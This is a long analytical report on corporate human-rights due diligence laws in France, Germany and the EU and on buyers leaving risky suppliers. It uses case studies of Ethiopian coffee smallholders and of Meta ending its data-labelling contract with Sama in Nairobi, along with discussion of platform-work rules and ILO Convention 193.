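The French duty of vigilance law of 2017 requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to publish a vigilance plan. According to the Asser Institute's *Mandatory human rights due diligence in practice*, the plan must include a risk map, regular assessments of subsidiaries and suppliers, preventive actions, an alert system, and monitoring of whether the plan works. None of these is a rule about when to suspend or end a business relationship.

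Campaign groups and affected people enforce the law by sending a company a formal notice and then taking it to court. They can seek damages for harm that an adequate plan would have prevented. They can also seek an injunction ordering the company to improve its plan, even before anyone is hurt. According to *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs*, an appeal judgment against the postal company La Poste set out more concrete expectations for what a plan must contain.

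The Bundestag's *Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2021) gives more detail on leaving. It applied from 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and from 2024 to those with at least 1,000. A company that finds a violation at a direct supplier and can't end it in the foreseeable future must draw up a plan with a concrete timetable. In particular, it must consider working out a solution with the supplier, joining other buyers to gain influence, and suspending the relationship while the supplier reduces the risk.

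The company has to end the relationship only if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation is very serious.
- The plan has run its course and has not fixed the problem.
- The company has no milder means left, and no prospect of gaining more influence.

The Act also states that a company need not leave a country merely because that country hasn't ratified one of the listed human rights treaties, which is a sensible guard against a de facto boycott.

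A company that breaches the German Act risks fines and exclusion from public contracts, but the breach does not create civil liability. The government has also been weakening enforcement. In September 2025 the economics ministry told the office that enforces the Act to pursue only "serious" violations, and in November the office switched off the form that companies used for their annual reports, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). In July 2026 the governing parties agreed to copy the EU directive exactly, which would leave about 150 German companies subject to the duty, according to van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026).

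### The EU directive after its amendments

The EU adopted its due diligence directive in 2024, delayed it in April 2025, and delayed and narrowed it in February 2026. The second change followed months of pressure from businesses and from governments including the United States and Qatar, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Countries Give Final Approval to Weaken Company Sustainability Laws* (2026). It raised the thresholds from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. The directive also covers non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover, regardless of how many people they employ.

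Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass their own versions of the directive. Companies must comply a year later, and their reporting duty begins with financial years that start in 2030. No company has had to obey the directive yet, so claims about its effects are still predictions.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends the duty upstream to the extraction of raw materials. Downstream, the duty covers only firms that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, and it does not cover what customers do with the product.

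The European Commission had proposed limiting due diligence to companies' own operations, subsidiaries and direct business partners, but the final law goes further, according to Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin had warned that such a limit would encourage trade through legal havens. Under it, a company could have bought Congolese ore from a trader in an opaque jurisdiction with no duty to investigate the trader's own suppliers.

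The EU also changed what happens when a company's efforts fail. In the 2024 version, quoted by the Ethical Trading Initiative, a company had to terminate the relationship if the potential harm was severe and its action plan had failed or had no reasonable chance of success. The amendments removed that duty. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), the company must instead do the following, as a last resort and until the harm is addressed:

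1. It makes no new agreements with the business partner and doesn't extend existing ones.
2. It suspends the activities concerned, if the law governing the contract allows this.
3. It adopts a stronger action plan, if there is a reasonable expectation that the plan will work.

Before suspending, the company must assess whether doing so would cause harm "manifestly more severe" than the harm it has failed to stop. If it would, the company may stay, but it must be ready to explain why to the regulator and keep monitoring the problem. A company that does suspend must give reasonable notice, take steps to limit the damage and keep the decision under review.

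The word "manifestly" makes the exception hard to meet. Suppose a factory makes its staff work dangerous hours, and half of them would lose their jobs if the buyer suspended business with it. If the job losses seem somewhat worse than the hours, but not obviously so, the exception doesn't apply.

The company also doesn't have to ask the workers which they would prefer. The amendments dropped the 2024 version's requirement to consult affected people before deciding to suspend or terminate, according to *Technical brief Provisional agreement breakdown CSDDD CSRD* (2025). Yet the workers are the most likely to know whether they could find other jobs.

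| Law | If the company stays | Suspension | Termination | Civil liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2017 | Preventive actions and monitoring | No specific rule in the plan's required parts | No specific rule in the plan's required parts | Yes, for harm linked to an inadequate plan |
| Germany, 2021 | Plan with a timetable | One option while fixing the problem | Required only for very serious violations, after other means fail | None under the Act |
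| EU, 2024 version | Stronger action plan | Temporary, if the plan is likely to work | Required if the plan fails or is hopeless, and the harm is severe | EU-wide rules |
| EU, 2026 version | No penalty while the plan has a reasonable chance | Last resort, until the company has addressed the harm | Not required | Left to national law |

### Protection for buyers that stay

The protection in the last row is the most useful change for preventing withdrawal. As long as the stronger plan has a reasonable chance of working, regulators can't penalize a company, and courts can't hold it liable under the directive, merely for continuing to deal with the supplier. This goes further than the United Nations principles, under which a company that stays should accept the consequences.

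In the stay-or-leave model, a complete defence was enough to make a buyer with an exit cost of 55 improve conditions. The directive removes only the legal part of the risk. If half of *L* comes from fines and legal claims and half from lost customers, improving conditions costs the buyer 50 + 0.05*L*, and the buyer does so only when *L* is between about 89 and 100. Above 100, it leaves, because the remaining risk of losing customers makes staying more expensive than leaving.

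The Malaysian smelter that left eastern Congo in 2011 did so because its electronics customers wanted tagged ore. A regulator's promise not to impose a fine would not have changed that.

Suspension can also have much the same effect as termination. The European Union sees it as a way to gain leverage, because the supplier wants the orders back. A buyer gains little leverage by suspending if it takes 5% of a factory's output and a lot if it takes 60%, but in the second case the workers may lose their wages for as long as the suspension lasts, and the directive sets no maximum. A factory that needs each season's orders to stay open could close before it finished the repairs.

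Both laws also make it possible for a buyer to leave without first trying to improve conditions. The German Act lists the conditions under which a company must terminate a relationship, but it doesn't forbid leaving earlier. The EU's duties to assess the harm, give notice and limit the damage apply to a company that suspends a relationship after its efforts have failed. A buyer that finds a risky country when it first maps its risks can let its contracts there run out and cite price or quality as the reason. It would then avoid most of the burden that the directive attaches to leaving. In the model, duties on leaving led a buyer to improve conditions only because it could not avoid them.

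### What companies did after the German and French laws

Customs records are better evidence than surveys of whether companies leave risky countries, because they show what companies did. Managers who say in a survey that their company will leave lose nothing if it stays, and companies that oppose a law have a reason to exaggerate.

The business-funded German Economic Institute published one such comparison in its magazine, iwd. German goods imports fell by about 10% in 2023, the year the Act took effect, but imports from the 44 least developed countries fell by about 22%, according to *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025). If imports from these countries had fallen only as much as total imports, they would have been about 15% higher.

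This raw comparison doesn't separate companies under the Act from the rest or adjust for the different mix of goods that the poorest countries sell. If German shops had too many clothes in stock that year, for example, imports from Bangladesh would have fallen with or without a law. Imports from the poorest countries grew again in 2024, and the magazine suggests that companies may have doubted the Act would survive. But the Act's threshold also dropped that year, from 3,000 employees to 1,000. If the Act had been driving buyers away, extending it to many more companies should have made the fall worse.

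Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence that the German Act made companies leave. They used detailed customs data to study how smaller, unlisted firms reacted when news related to the Act led them to expect that they would be held responsible for harm outside their own operations. Imports from sectors with high environmental and social risks fell substantially. Most of the fall came from ended import relationships rather than smaller orders, which suggests that firms cut ties with high-risk suppliers. Among firms audited by one of the four largest accounting companies, the cuts were large enough to change their overall foreign purchasing.

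Smaller firms plausibly reacted this way because they have little leverage. Many are also below the Act's threshold, so they may have been responding to larger customers passing their own duties down the chain. The EU's 2026 limits on requesting information from companies with fewer than 5,000 employees might reduce that pressure. Customs data can't show whether the firms tried to fix anything before they left, or what happened to workers at the suppliers they dropped.

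In France, by contrast, researchers concluded that the due diligence law had no measurable effect on where companies bought. Their study, presented at CEPII, a public economics institute in Paris, combined administrative data on French companies with a measure of human rights in the countries they bought from. Companies that were covered by the law and exposed to human rights risks were buying less from high-risk markets, but the decline had begun before the law and simply continued afterwards.

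This shows how easily a study could attribute an older trend to a law. Suppose imports from risky countries fell by 5% a year both before and after a law. Average imports would be clearly lower after the law, even though it had changed nothing. French companies did move trade away from high-risk suppliers, so those suppliers' workers may have lost just as much as if the law had caused the shift.

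Durach and Wang also studied the French law, using data on companies' finances and supplier networks. They found that the number of suppliers stayed broadly stable, according to ESCP Business School's *Berlin Research News*. That counts against a mass departure, but a company that replaced 20 of its 100 suppliers with 20 in safer countries would still have 100.

Reinsberg and Steinert (2025), in *The French duty of vigilance law*, compared the performance of 11,504 French firms and found no evidence that the law reduced profits. The University of Zurich's *Ethical Supply Chains* presents this as a reply to business lobbies that predict economic damage. The finding is a fair reply on costs but gives little evidence about withdrawal, because a company with a low exit cost could protect its profits by leaving.

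### Coffee from Ethiopian smallholders

The EU Deforestation Regulation of 2023 works more like an import ban than like the directive. It covers coffee, cocoa, palm oil, soya, rubber, cattle and wood, and many products made from them. An importer may sell these goods in the EU only if they were produced legally and come from land that has not been deforested since the end of 2020. The importer must supply the coordinates of every plot where the goods were produced. A single point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares, but a larger plot usually needs an outline.

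Smallholders grow most of Ethiopia's coffee, usually on far less than four hectares, so each farm needs only one pair of coordinates. The difficulty is the number of farms. If each sells 300 kilograms a year, a 19-tonne container holds beans from more than 60 farms, and one farm without coordinates is enough to keep the whole container out of the EU. A large estate elsewhere could fill the same container from one mapped plot.

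Recording the points need not be expensive. If it cost $5 a farm, mapping those 60 farms would cost about $300, or 0.3% of the container's value with beans at $5 a kilogram. Keeping mapped and unmapped beans apart is harder, because farmers often sell to a local collector or washing station that mixes the harvests of many farms. The European importer never meets these farmers, so it depends on a cooperative, an exporter or the government to map the farms and keep unmapped beans out of the sacks.

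Unlike the directive, the regulation doesn't protect buyers that stay. An importer that is still mapping its farmers can't sell beans from those it hasn't mapped, so it has a strong reason to buy from an estate in the meantime. Roasters that want the particular taste of Ethiopian coffee have more reason to pay for the mapping than those that put it in a blend.

Importers have warned that they would buy less from Ethiopian smallholders, but these warnings are only stated intentions. To show that the regulation caused them to buy less, a study would have to find that European purchases from Ethiopia fell relative to both non-EU buyers' purchases from Ethiopia and European purchases from countries with larger farms.

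The postponements make such a study difficult. The EU first moved the start from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, then by another year for large and medium-sized companies. Buyers could have left before any of these dates and come back after a delay, so no single date cleanly separates the periods before and after the rules. *Neuregelung des Rechts über entwaldungsfreie Produkte geplant* (Hausding, 2026) reports that Germany was still working on its national rules in November 2026, when the Bundestag scheduled a vote on a bill about deforestation-free products.

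The delays give farmers more time to prepare, which helps to avoid repeating the mistake made in Congo, where buyers demanded tags before most mines could get them. But a cooperative that mapped its members' farms in 2024 has paid for something that buyers didn't yet need, and others have learned that they may be better off waiting for the next delay.

### Liability or contracts?

Critics of these laws think liability itself leads companies to withdraw. *The Unintended Consequences of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a legal article written before any member state had put the directive into national law, predicts damage from what it calls irresponsible de-risking. König and Davies, discussed earlier, also expect companies to withdraw.

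The French and German results are evidence against the claim that liability alone drives buyers away. France allows victims to sue and Germany's Act does not, yet the German law appears to have had the larger effect. The comparison is a weak test, because the German study looked at smaller firms and the French one at companies under the law, and because French companies may think a lawsuit unlikely. Still, it suggests that removing the EU-wide liability rules, as the 2026 amendments did, won't be enough to stop buyers from leaving.

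Defenders of the laws blame the way companies write their contracts. The Responsible Contracting Project, based at Rutgers Law School, describes contracts as the legal links of global supply chains, because they bind a supplier even where local law is weak. A buyer can require a supplier to promise perfect conditions in the contract while paying too little for the supplier to provide them. If an abuse comes to light, the supplier has broken its promise, and the buyer can leave at once without paying for notice or repairs.

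In the model, such a clause lowers the cost of leaving. A law could raise that cost by 30, enough to make some buyers improve conditions, but a standard contract with the clause could cancel that increase.

Defenders of these laws would also require buyers to pay prices that cover the cost of safe work, avoid last-minute changes to orders, and give notice before leaving. Some of this is already law in Germany, where the Act requires purchasing practices that prevent or minimize the risks a company has found, though it also requires companies to seek contractual assurances from their direct suppliers. The Bangladesh Accord's commitments on prices and orders went further, but brands joined it voluntarily.

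The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since liability gives a buyer a reason to act and the contract affects whether acting is cheaper than leaving. Customs records don't show the terms of a contract, so the French and German trade studies can't distinguish buyers that paid for improvements from those that only collected promises. Under the amended directive, a company that has used contract clauses to support its due diligence can still be liable under national law. The European Commission must publish guidance on model clauses by July 2027, but companies won't have to follow it.

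## Meta, Sama and the data labelling jobs lost in Nairobi

Customs records showed that German companies were dropping suppliers, but they don't cover labelled data. Evidence about buyers withdrawing from AI labour comes from redundancy notices, lawsuits and journalists. The best-documented case is in Nairobi, where Meta ended a contract with the outsourcing company Sama in 2026. Sama then made 1,108 people redundant, and by November it was closing down.

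Publicity, lawsuits and commercial decisions caused the job losses in Nairobi, not a due diligence mandate. The case shows how easily a buyer of labelled data can leave, but not whether a mandate would make buyers more or less likely to do so.

### The work and the pay

Sama, formerly Samasource, started in 2008 as a social enterprise that offered digital work to people in poor communities, a model its supporters call impact sourcing. It had its headquarters in San Francisco and staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Its annotators trained AI systems by drawing boxes around objects in pictures and labelling video and speech, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments*. Meta first hired Sama for data labelling in 2017, according to Vota's *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026).

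From 2019, Sama's Nairobi staff also moderated content for Facebook, deciding whether reported posts broke the rules. Sama did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). One moderator in the article had taught science to university students. Moderators spent hours each day looking at graphic violence, sexual abuse and hate speech, often for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*.

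Critics of Sama quote the hourly wage, while Sama says it paid a living wage, but they may be describing much the same pay. At 45 hours a week, $1.50 an hour comes to about $290 a month. Vota puts pay at Sama's delivery centre at about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. The work could be a good job by local standards and still cost the client very little. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

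### Lawsuits and two early exits

In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a moderator, led an attempt to form a union, and Sama dismissed him. In the dismissal letter, reported by TIME magazine, Sama wrote that Motaung's actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him because he had bullied and coerced colleagues. Even if that is true, the letter suggests that fear of losing Meta affected how Sama treated its staff years before Meta left.

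Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. The petition alleged unpaid overtime, unequal pay for equal work, unlawful deductions and wrongful dismissal, according to a press release circulated on KICTANet (2022), a Kenyan technology policy forum. It also alleged that misleading job advertisements had tricked people into the work, which amounted to forced labour, and that Sama had brought in recruits under false pretences, which amounted to human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

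The Next Web reports that 81% of the 144 Sama moderators who had clinical assessments, or about 117 people, had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The 144 were not a random sample, so the rate among all moderators may have been lower. But 117 is still a large number compared with the roughly 200 jobs cut when the operation closed.

Sama itself ended two lines of work before Meta ended the third. In early 2022 it pulled out of a contract with OpenAI ahead of schedule. The workers had been labelling data for ChatGPT's content filter at less than $2 an hour, according to a TIME investigation that BigDATAwire summarised. Most of the roughly three dozen people on the project moved to work at Sama that paid even less than the rate that caused the scandal, and the others lost their jobs.

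In January 2023 Sama left content moderation. It cut about 200 jobs, around 3% of its staff, and said it would concentrate on computer vision, AI that interprets images. Sama later said it regretted taking on the moderation work.

Facebook still needed moderators, and another outsourcing company, Majorel, took over the work. Sama's staff might have moved to Majorel, but they allege that Meta told it not to hire them. If that is true, the change of contractor harmed them far more than it needed to. In Bangladesh, by contrast, the Accord's brands had promised to make reasonable efforts to find new jobs for workers whose factories lost their orders.

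Forty-three moderators sued in March 2023, and the number of claimants later grew to 184. According to Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, the moderators argued that Meta was responsible for their working conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta replied that it was not their employer and that Kenya's employment court had no authority over a foreign company.

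The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that in April 2023 a judge ruled that the court could hear the case and upheld an earlier order suspending the dismissals. According to CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages*, Sama then stopped paying the workers, and the court ordered it to pay their back wages. The orders made it more expensive to end the work, as a legal duty on departing buyers might. But Sama had to pay the wages, even though the workers had been moderating Meta's content.

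The risk of companies leaving Kenya also affected its politics. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, tech workers challenging a bill in court say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also say the parliamentary majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw investments unless the bill passed.

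### What annotators saw through Meta's glasses

After 2023 Sama kept labelling data for Meta, work that is usually less distressing than moderation. Some of the data came from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which take photos and videos of whatever the wearer is looking at. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as the year before.

On 27 February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with the people who labelled this footage. They said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses say they see users' most intimate moments* (2026). In one clip, the wearer had put the glasses on a bedside table, and the wearer's wife came in and undressed. Sama's staff had signed strict confidentiality agreements,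 so those who spoke took a risk.

The wearers had agreed to share data for AI training, though many probably didn't realise that a person might watch it, and the people around them had not agreed to anything. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) reports Meta's reply that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, and filters the data first to protect privacy. The filtering includes blurring faces, but The Next Web reports that workers could see faces, bodies and personal documents. Both accounts could be true if the filter often failed.

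On 4 March two plaintiffs filed a class action in the United States, accusing Meta of not disclosing that footage went to a Kenyan subcontractor. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta asking for information, and Kenya's opened an investigation. These actions mainly concerned the privacy of people in the footage, not the pay or health of the workers who watched it. Meta may therefore have been more worried about losing customers' trust than about a labour scandal.

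Meta paused its work with Sama while it looked into the reports and later ended the contract, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors After They Reportedly Saw People Have Sex on Ray-Ban Glasses*. Sama tried to keep the work but failed. On 16 April, 48 days after the Swedish reports, it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, most of them tied to the cancelled programme, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Next Web reports that the employees had six days' notice.

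Sama said it was following Kenya's Employment Act and had always given its staff living wages, medical benefits and on-site counselling (Kimani, 2026, *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees after Facebook parent Meta ends Nairobi office contract*).

### Why did Meta leave?

Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards", but did not say which standards or when it had assessed them. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed", and that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing workers for speaking out and was really enforcing "standards of secrecy". WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* notes that Meta had not directly addressed the accusation.

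Meta's explanation and Wambalo's may both be true. If the standard Sama failed to meet was confidentiality, Meta left because workers had talked to journalists. Meta could also have wanted to distance itself from a scandal, even if Sama had broken no rule and Meta had no wish to punish anyone. The timing fits all three explanations. The termination notice would help to decide between them, especially if it named a standard or gave Sama a chance to fix the problem.

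General concern about working conditions is a less convincing explanation for the loss of the contract. Meta had kept using Sama through years of lawsuits over the moderators' treatment. In December 2025, Fairwork, an Oxford University project that scores companies on labour standards, published an assessment of Sama that summarised changes the company had made (Fairwork, 2025). Whether or not those changes were substantial, they didn't prevent the loss of the contract.

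Leaving Sama also did little for the people in the footage, because the glasses record the same bedrooms whichever company labels the video, and Meta decides what to collect and how to filter it. To stop the harm, as the United Nations principles require, Meta would have had to filter the footage better or send less of it to human reviewers. It could have done either without changing contractors.

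In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta's evasion of corporate accountability*, the labour rights group Equidem accuses Meta of walking away when it could have corrected the harm. On the public evidence, this seems mostly fair. Meta's contract supported more than a thousand of Sama's jobs in Nairobi, so Meta had far more leverage than a clothing brand that takes 5% of a factory's output. However, Meta paused the work before ending it, and may have changed its filters without announcing it.

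### What a Sama job was worth

There is unusually good evidence on what Sama's jobs did for the people who got them. David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, economists at MIT, worked with the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action to study 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's AI training course. They randomly assigned applicants to get the training, the training plus a referral to a job at Sama's delivery centre, or neither. Vota summarises the results:

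- Training plus a referral raised monthly earnings by 37% relative to the comparison group, and by 60% among women. It also cut unemployment by 10 percentage points.
- People who got only the training showed no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years.

The benefit therefore came from access to the job. The course taught applicants little that other employers would pay for, which is discouraging for anyone who has to leave Sama. But working at Sama may have taught them more than the course did. Former delivery centre workers still reported higher earnings at the end of the study, though that comparison wasn't randomised, and people who leave for a better offer may have been unusually capable already.

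The 37% also probably understates the gain for those who worked at Sama, because it is an average over everyone who got a referral. If, for example, only half of them had taken a Sama job because of the referral, and the referral had done nothing for the rest, the gain for those who took the jobs would be about 74%.

The study measured what happened when people gained access to a job, which could be quite different from what happens when they lose one. Reversing the result to estimate the harm from the 2026 redundancies would give a loss of 27%, for a worker whose pay had risen from 100 to 137 and then fell back to 100. That could understate the harm, because someone who has just lost a job may earn nothing for months and may have taken on rent or school fees that only the old salary could cover.

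The study also took place while Sama was hiring for a large client contract, and workers left one at a time. In April 2026, more than a thousand people with similar skills began looking for work at the same time. Across Kenya, companies cut jobs in May for the first time in 15 months (Ndege, 2026, *Kenyan companies cut jobs after 15-month hiring streak*). Some of the harm probably fell on job seekers who had never worked at Sama but were competing for the same vacancies, and an experiment that places a few hundred people in jobs can't measure that effect.

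At the $301 a month reported in the study, 1,108 jobs paid about $330,000 a month in total. The workers' net loss would be smaller once some of them found other jobs, and the total would be different if Sama's pay had changed since the study.

Sama's own follow-up data can't fill the gap. When an outside auditor examined the evidence in 2016, only 32% of the former workers Sama sampled had completed its survey. A case study hosted by the World Bank reports that 85% of former workers went on working or studying, but that figure comes from the same survey design. With a 32% response rate and a result of 85%, the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 95%, depending on what happened to the people who didn't reply.

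Vota, who once promoted this kind of work as a route out of poverty, now faults its funders for ignoring the risk that a client would leave. The Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, had treated impact sourcing as a development strategy. But clients had told researchers that the social benefit was only "the cherry on top". A buyer with that view has little reason to stay when a contractor embarrasses it.

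### Where the work and the workers went

It isn't clear who labels the footage now. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, cites reports that Majorel replaced Sama. But Majorel had taken over Sama's moderation work in 2023, so these reports may have confused the two events. If Meta gave the labelling to another company in Nairobi, the city lost fewer than 1,108 jobs, although the people Sama dismissed may not have got the new ones. If Meta moved the labelling abroad or automated it, Nairobi lost all of the work.

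Either way, Meta seems to have found it easy to leave. It ended the contract within seven weeks of the scandal, while sales of the glasses were growing fast. A clothing brand that leaves Bangladesh has to find sewing machines and trained operators elsewhere, but a new data-labelling contractor can deliver its work over the internet and mainly needs computers, a secure office and time to train its staff. Meta hasn't published what the switch cost, so this is an inference from how quickly it left.

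WageIndicator, a research organisation that collects data on pay, and the Data Labelers Association surveyed Kenyan data workers while the layoffs were under way. *Life After Meta* (WageIndicator, 2026) reports the results from 57 volunteers, who weren't necessarily former Sama staff. Their average age was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree.

In the month before the survey, men earned an average of 26,107 Kenyan shillings (about $200) from their main platform or employer, and women earned 21,850 (about $170). The men's average is about a third less than the $301 that Sama paid during the Atkin and Schoar study. Many of the other data jobs in Kenya therefore seem to have paid less than Sama's, but the two figures come from different years and different kinds of workers, so they can't be used to measure how much anyone's pay fell.

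Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future. The association also met many workers who planned to switch to other platforms, or to leave Nairobi for their home countries because they could no longer support themselves. Its president, Joan Kinyua, said workers had invested years in the field and "now they don't know where to turn".

Edwin Mwaura, who had been labelling data for eight years and kept his job, told WageIndicator that ordinary companies don't recognise his experience. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the finding that Sama's training had no measurable value without a Sama job. It fits less well with the higher earnings of people who had left Sama earlier. They may have earned more because they mostly chose when to leave and could wait until they found something better.

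### Remotasks leaves with less of a trace

Another buyer of data labelling had left Kenya two years earlier. In March 2024, Remotasks, an online platform owned by the US company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya and several other countries and gave little explanation. Its workers did small tasks on their own computers and had no employment contract with the platform.

Leaving was even simpler for Remotasks than for Meta. A platform can leave a country by blocking accounts there, with no contract with a local company to cancel and no local employees to make redundant. Sama's workers at least got notices under Kenyan law, which is how we know there were 1,108 workers. There is no such count for Remotasks, and no randomised study shows what its work had been worth to people. The Sama case is better documented but may be the milder one, because its staff had salaries, medical benefits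 and an employer they could take to court.

The two exits also had different triggers. Meta left after a scandal, whereas Remotasks dropped several countries at once without citing any abuse. Remotasks may have had less demand for the kind of work people there did, or found cheaper or more specialised workers elsewhere. If so, it left for ordinary commercial reasons rather than over abuse. *Life After Meta* still lists Remotasks among the platforms active in Kenya, so it may have returned, or the article may be describing an earlier period.

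### Claims against a company in liquidation

On 9 November 2026, TIME reported that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. The report, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026), was based on a letter the company had sent to its creditors.

Sama's explanation supports the argument that lawsuits can destroy the jobs of the people they are meant to help, but it is probably incomplete. Sama survived almost four years of litigation before Meta left, and closed less than seven months after. Losing its largest known client must have made the legal bills harder to pay, and the lawsuits may have made it harder to attract new clients. The liquidation also affects more people than the April redundancies did. If 200 jobs were 3% of Sama's staff in 2023, the company then employed about 6,700 people, although it may have been much smaller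 by the time it closed.

Nearly 200 former moderators were still suing Meta and Sama in 2026. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a case in which 30 people are claiming an average of 120 million shillings each, or over $900,000. That is about 250 years of pay at $301 a month, so a court may well award much less even if they win.

When a company goes into liquidation, its creditors share whatever money its assets raise. Workers who win damages from Sama might therefore get only part of what a court awards them, or nothing. Whether Meta is responsible now matters much more than it did when Sama was still in business. A week after TIME's report, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) covered a call by the Oversight Lab, an African technology rights group, for compensation and tighter regulation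 of outsourcing companies. The group argued that the current system leaves workers seeking payment from a contractor. If the courts accept Meta's argument that it never employed the moderators, they may be left with claims only against Sama, which may have no money to pay them.

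## What due diligence rules would do to data labelling work

Meta ended its contract with Sama about three years before the EU's due diligence directive begins to apply. From July 2029, a company of Meta's size will have to look for harm at contractors like Sama and try to fix it before suspending business with them. The directive covers only very large buyers, though. Buyers of labelled data can also usually leave a supplier more easily than buyers of clothing can.

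### Which rules reach the work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) covers the services a company buys as well as the goods. A company's "chain of activities" includes what its suppliers do to help develop a product or service, and labelling video for smart glasses fits that description. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

The minimum headcount applies only to companies based in the EU, which matters for AI companies because they can earn a lot with few employees. A French AI lab with €3 billion in sales and 2,000 employees would therefore have no duty to check its labellers, while an American rival with the same sales in the EU would.

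A separate EU law covers people who get their work through online platforms. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) presumes that they are employees if the platform directs and controls them, and requires a human to make any decision to close an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). But it applies only to work performed in the EU, so it protects an annotator in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi doing the same task for the same platform. If the law raises the cost of using workers in the EU, it gives platforms a reason to send the task to Nairobi.

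A new treaty could protect the annotator in Nairobi. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the kinds of work the treaty covers. The United States, where many of the largest buyers of labelled data are based, voted against it.

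The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it can't bind any country before June 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their government to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a notice from the global union federation BWI.

Even where it is in force, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) will do little about companies withdrawing, because it includes no minimum notice or severance pay. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a decision generated by an automated system, such as closing one person's account. When managers decide to leave a whole country, as Remotasks did in Kenya, the duty to explain probably doesn't apply, because no automated system made the decision.

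A ban on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful" account closures might help more. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads "unlawful" to include groundless or arbitrary closures. But De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and has reason to favour a broad reading, and courts may not agree.

Workers also need somewhere to bring a claim. Under the treaty, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern a worker's terms, taking the contract into account, but a platform's standard contract might name the law and courts of California. De Stefano points out that most claims are too small to be worth pursuing abroad. A worker in Nairobi who is owed $60 for unpaid tasks, for example, is unlikely to hire an American lawyer. De Stefano argues that the treaty's separate right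 to an accessible remedy should override such clauses, but recommends that countries write this into their own laws.

Each country that ratifies ILO Convention No 193 applies it to platforms operating and people working in its own territory, so a platform can bypass the treaty by moving its tasks to a country that hasn't ratified it. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026), an entry in an EU agency's database, therefore overstates the treaty's reach when it says platforms can't bypass it by operating across borders. It is also unclear whether the treaty covers office staff like Sama's. The treaty defines a platform as a business that organises work using automated decision-making, which may not describe an outsourcing company whose managers hand out the tasks.

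Kenya could make foreign clients liable on its own, but the stay-or-leave model suggests that clients with low exit costs would then move to another country. If Kenya instead shielded clients from liability, they would probably stay without improving conditions.

Kenyan workers have asked the government to amend three clauses of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 that they say favour foreign investors over local workers, Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. In July 2026, the Cabinet adopted an outsourcing policy and set up a standing committee on AI, according to *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy* (Whitehead, 2026).

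### Voluntary standards

Fairwork, the Oxford project that assessed Sama in December 2025, scores companies out of ten on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It awards points only on evidence, so a company's promises don't count. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only after the first.

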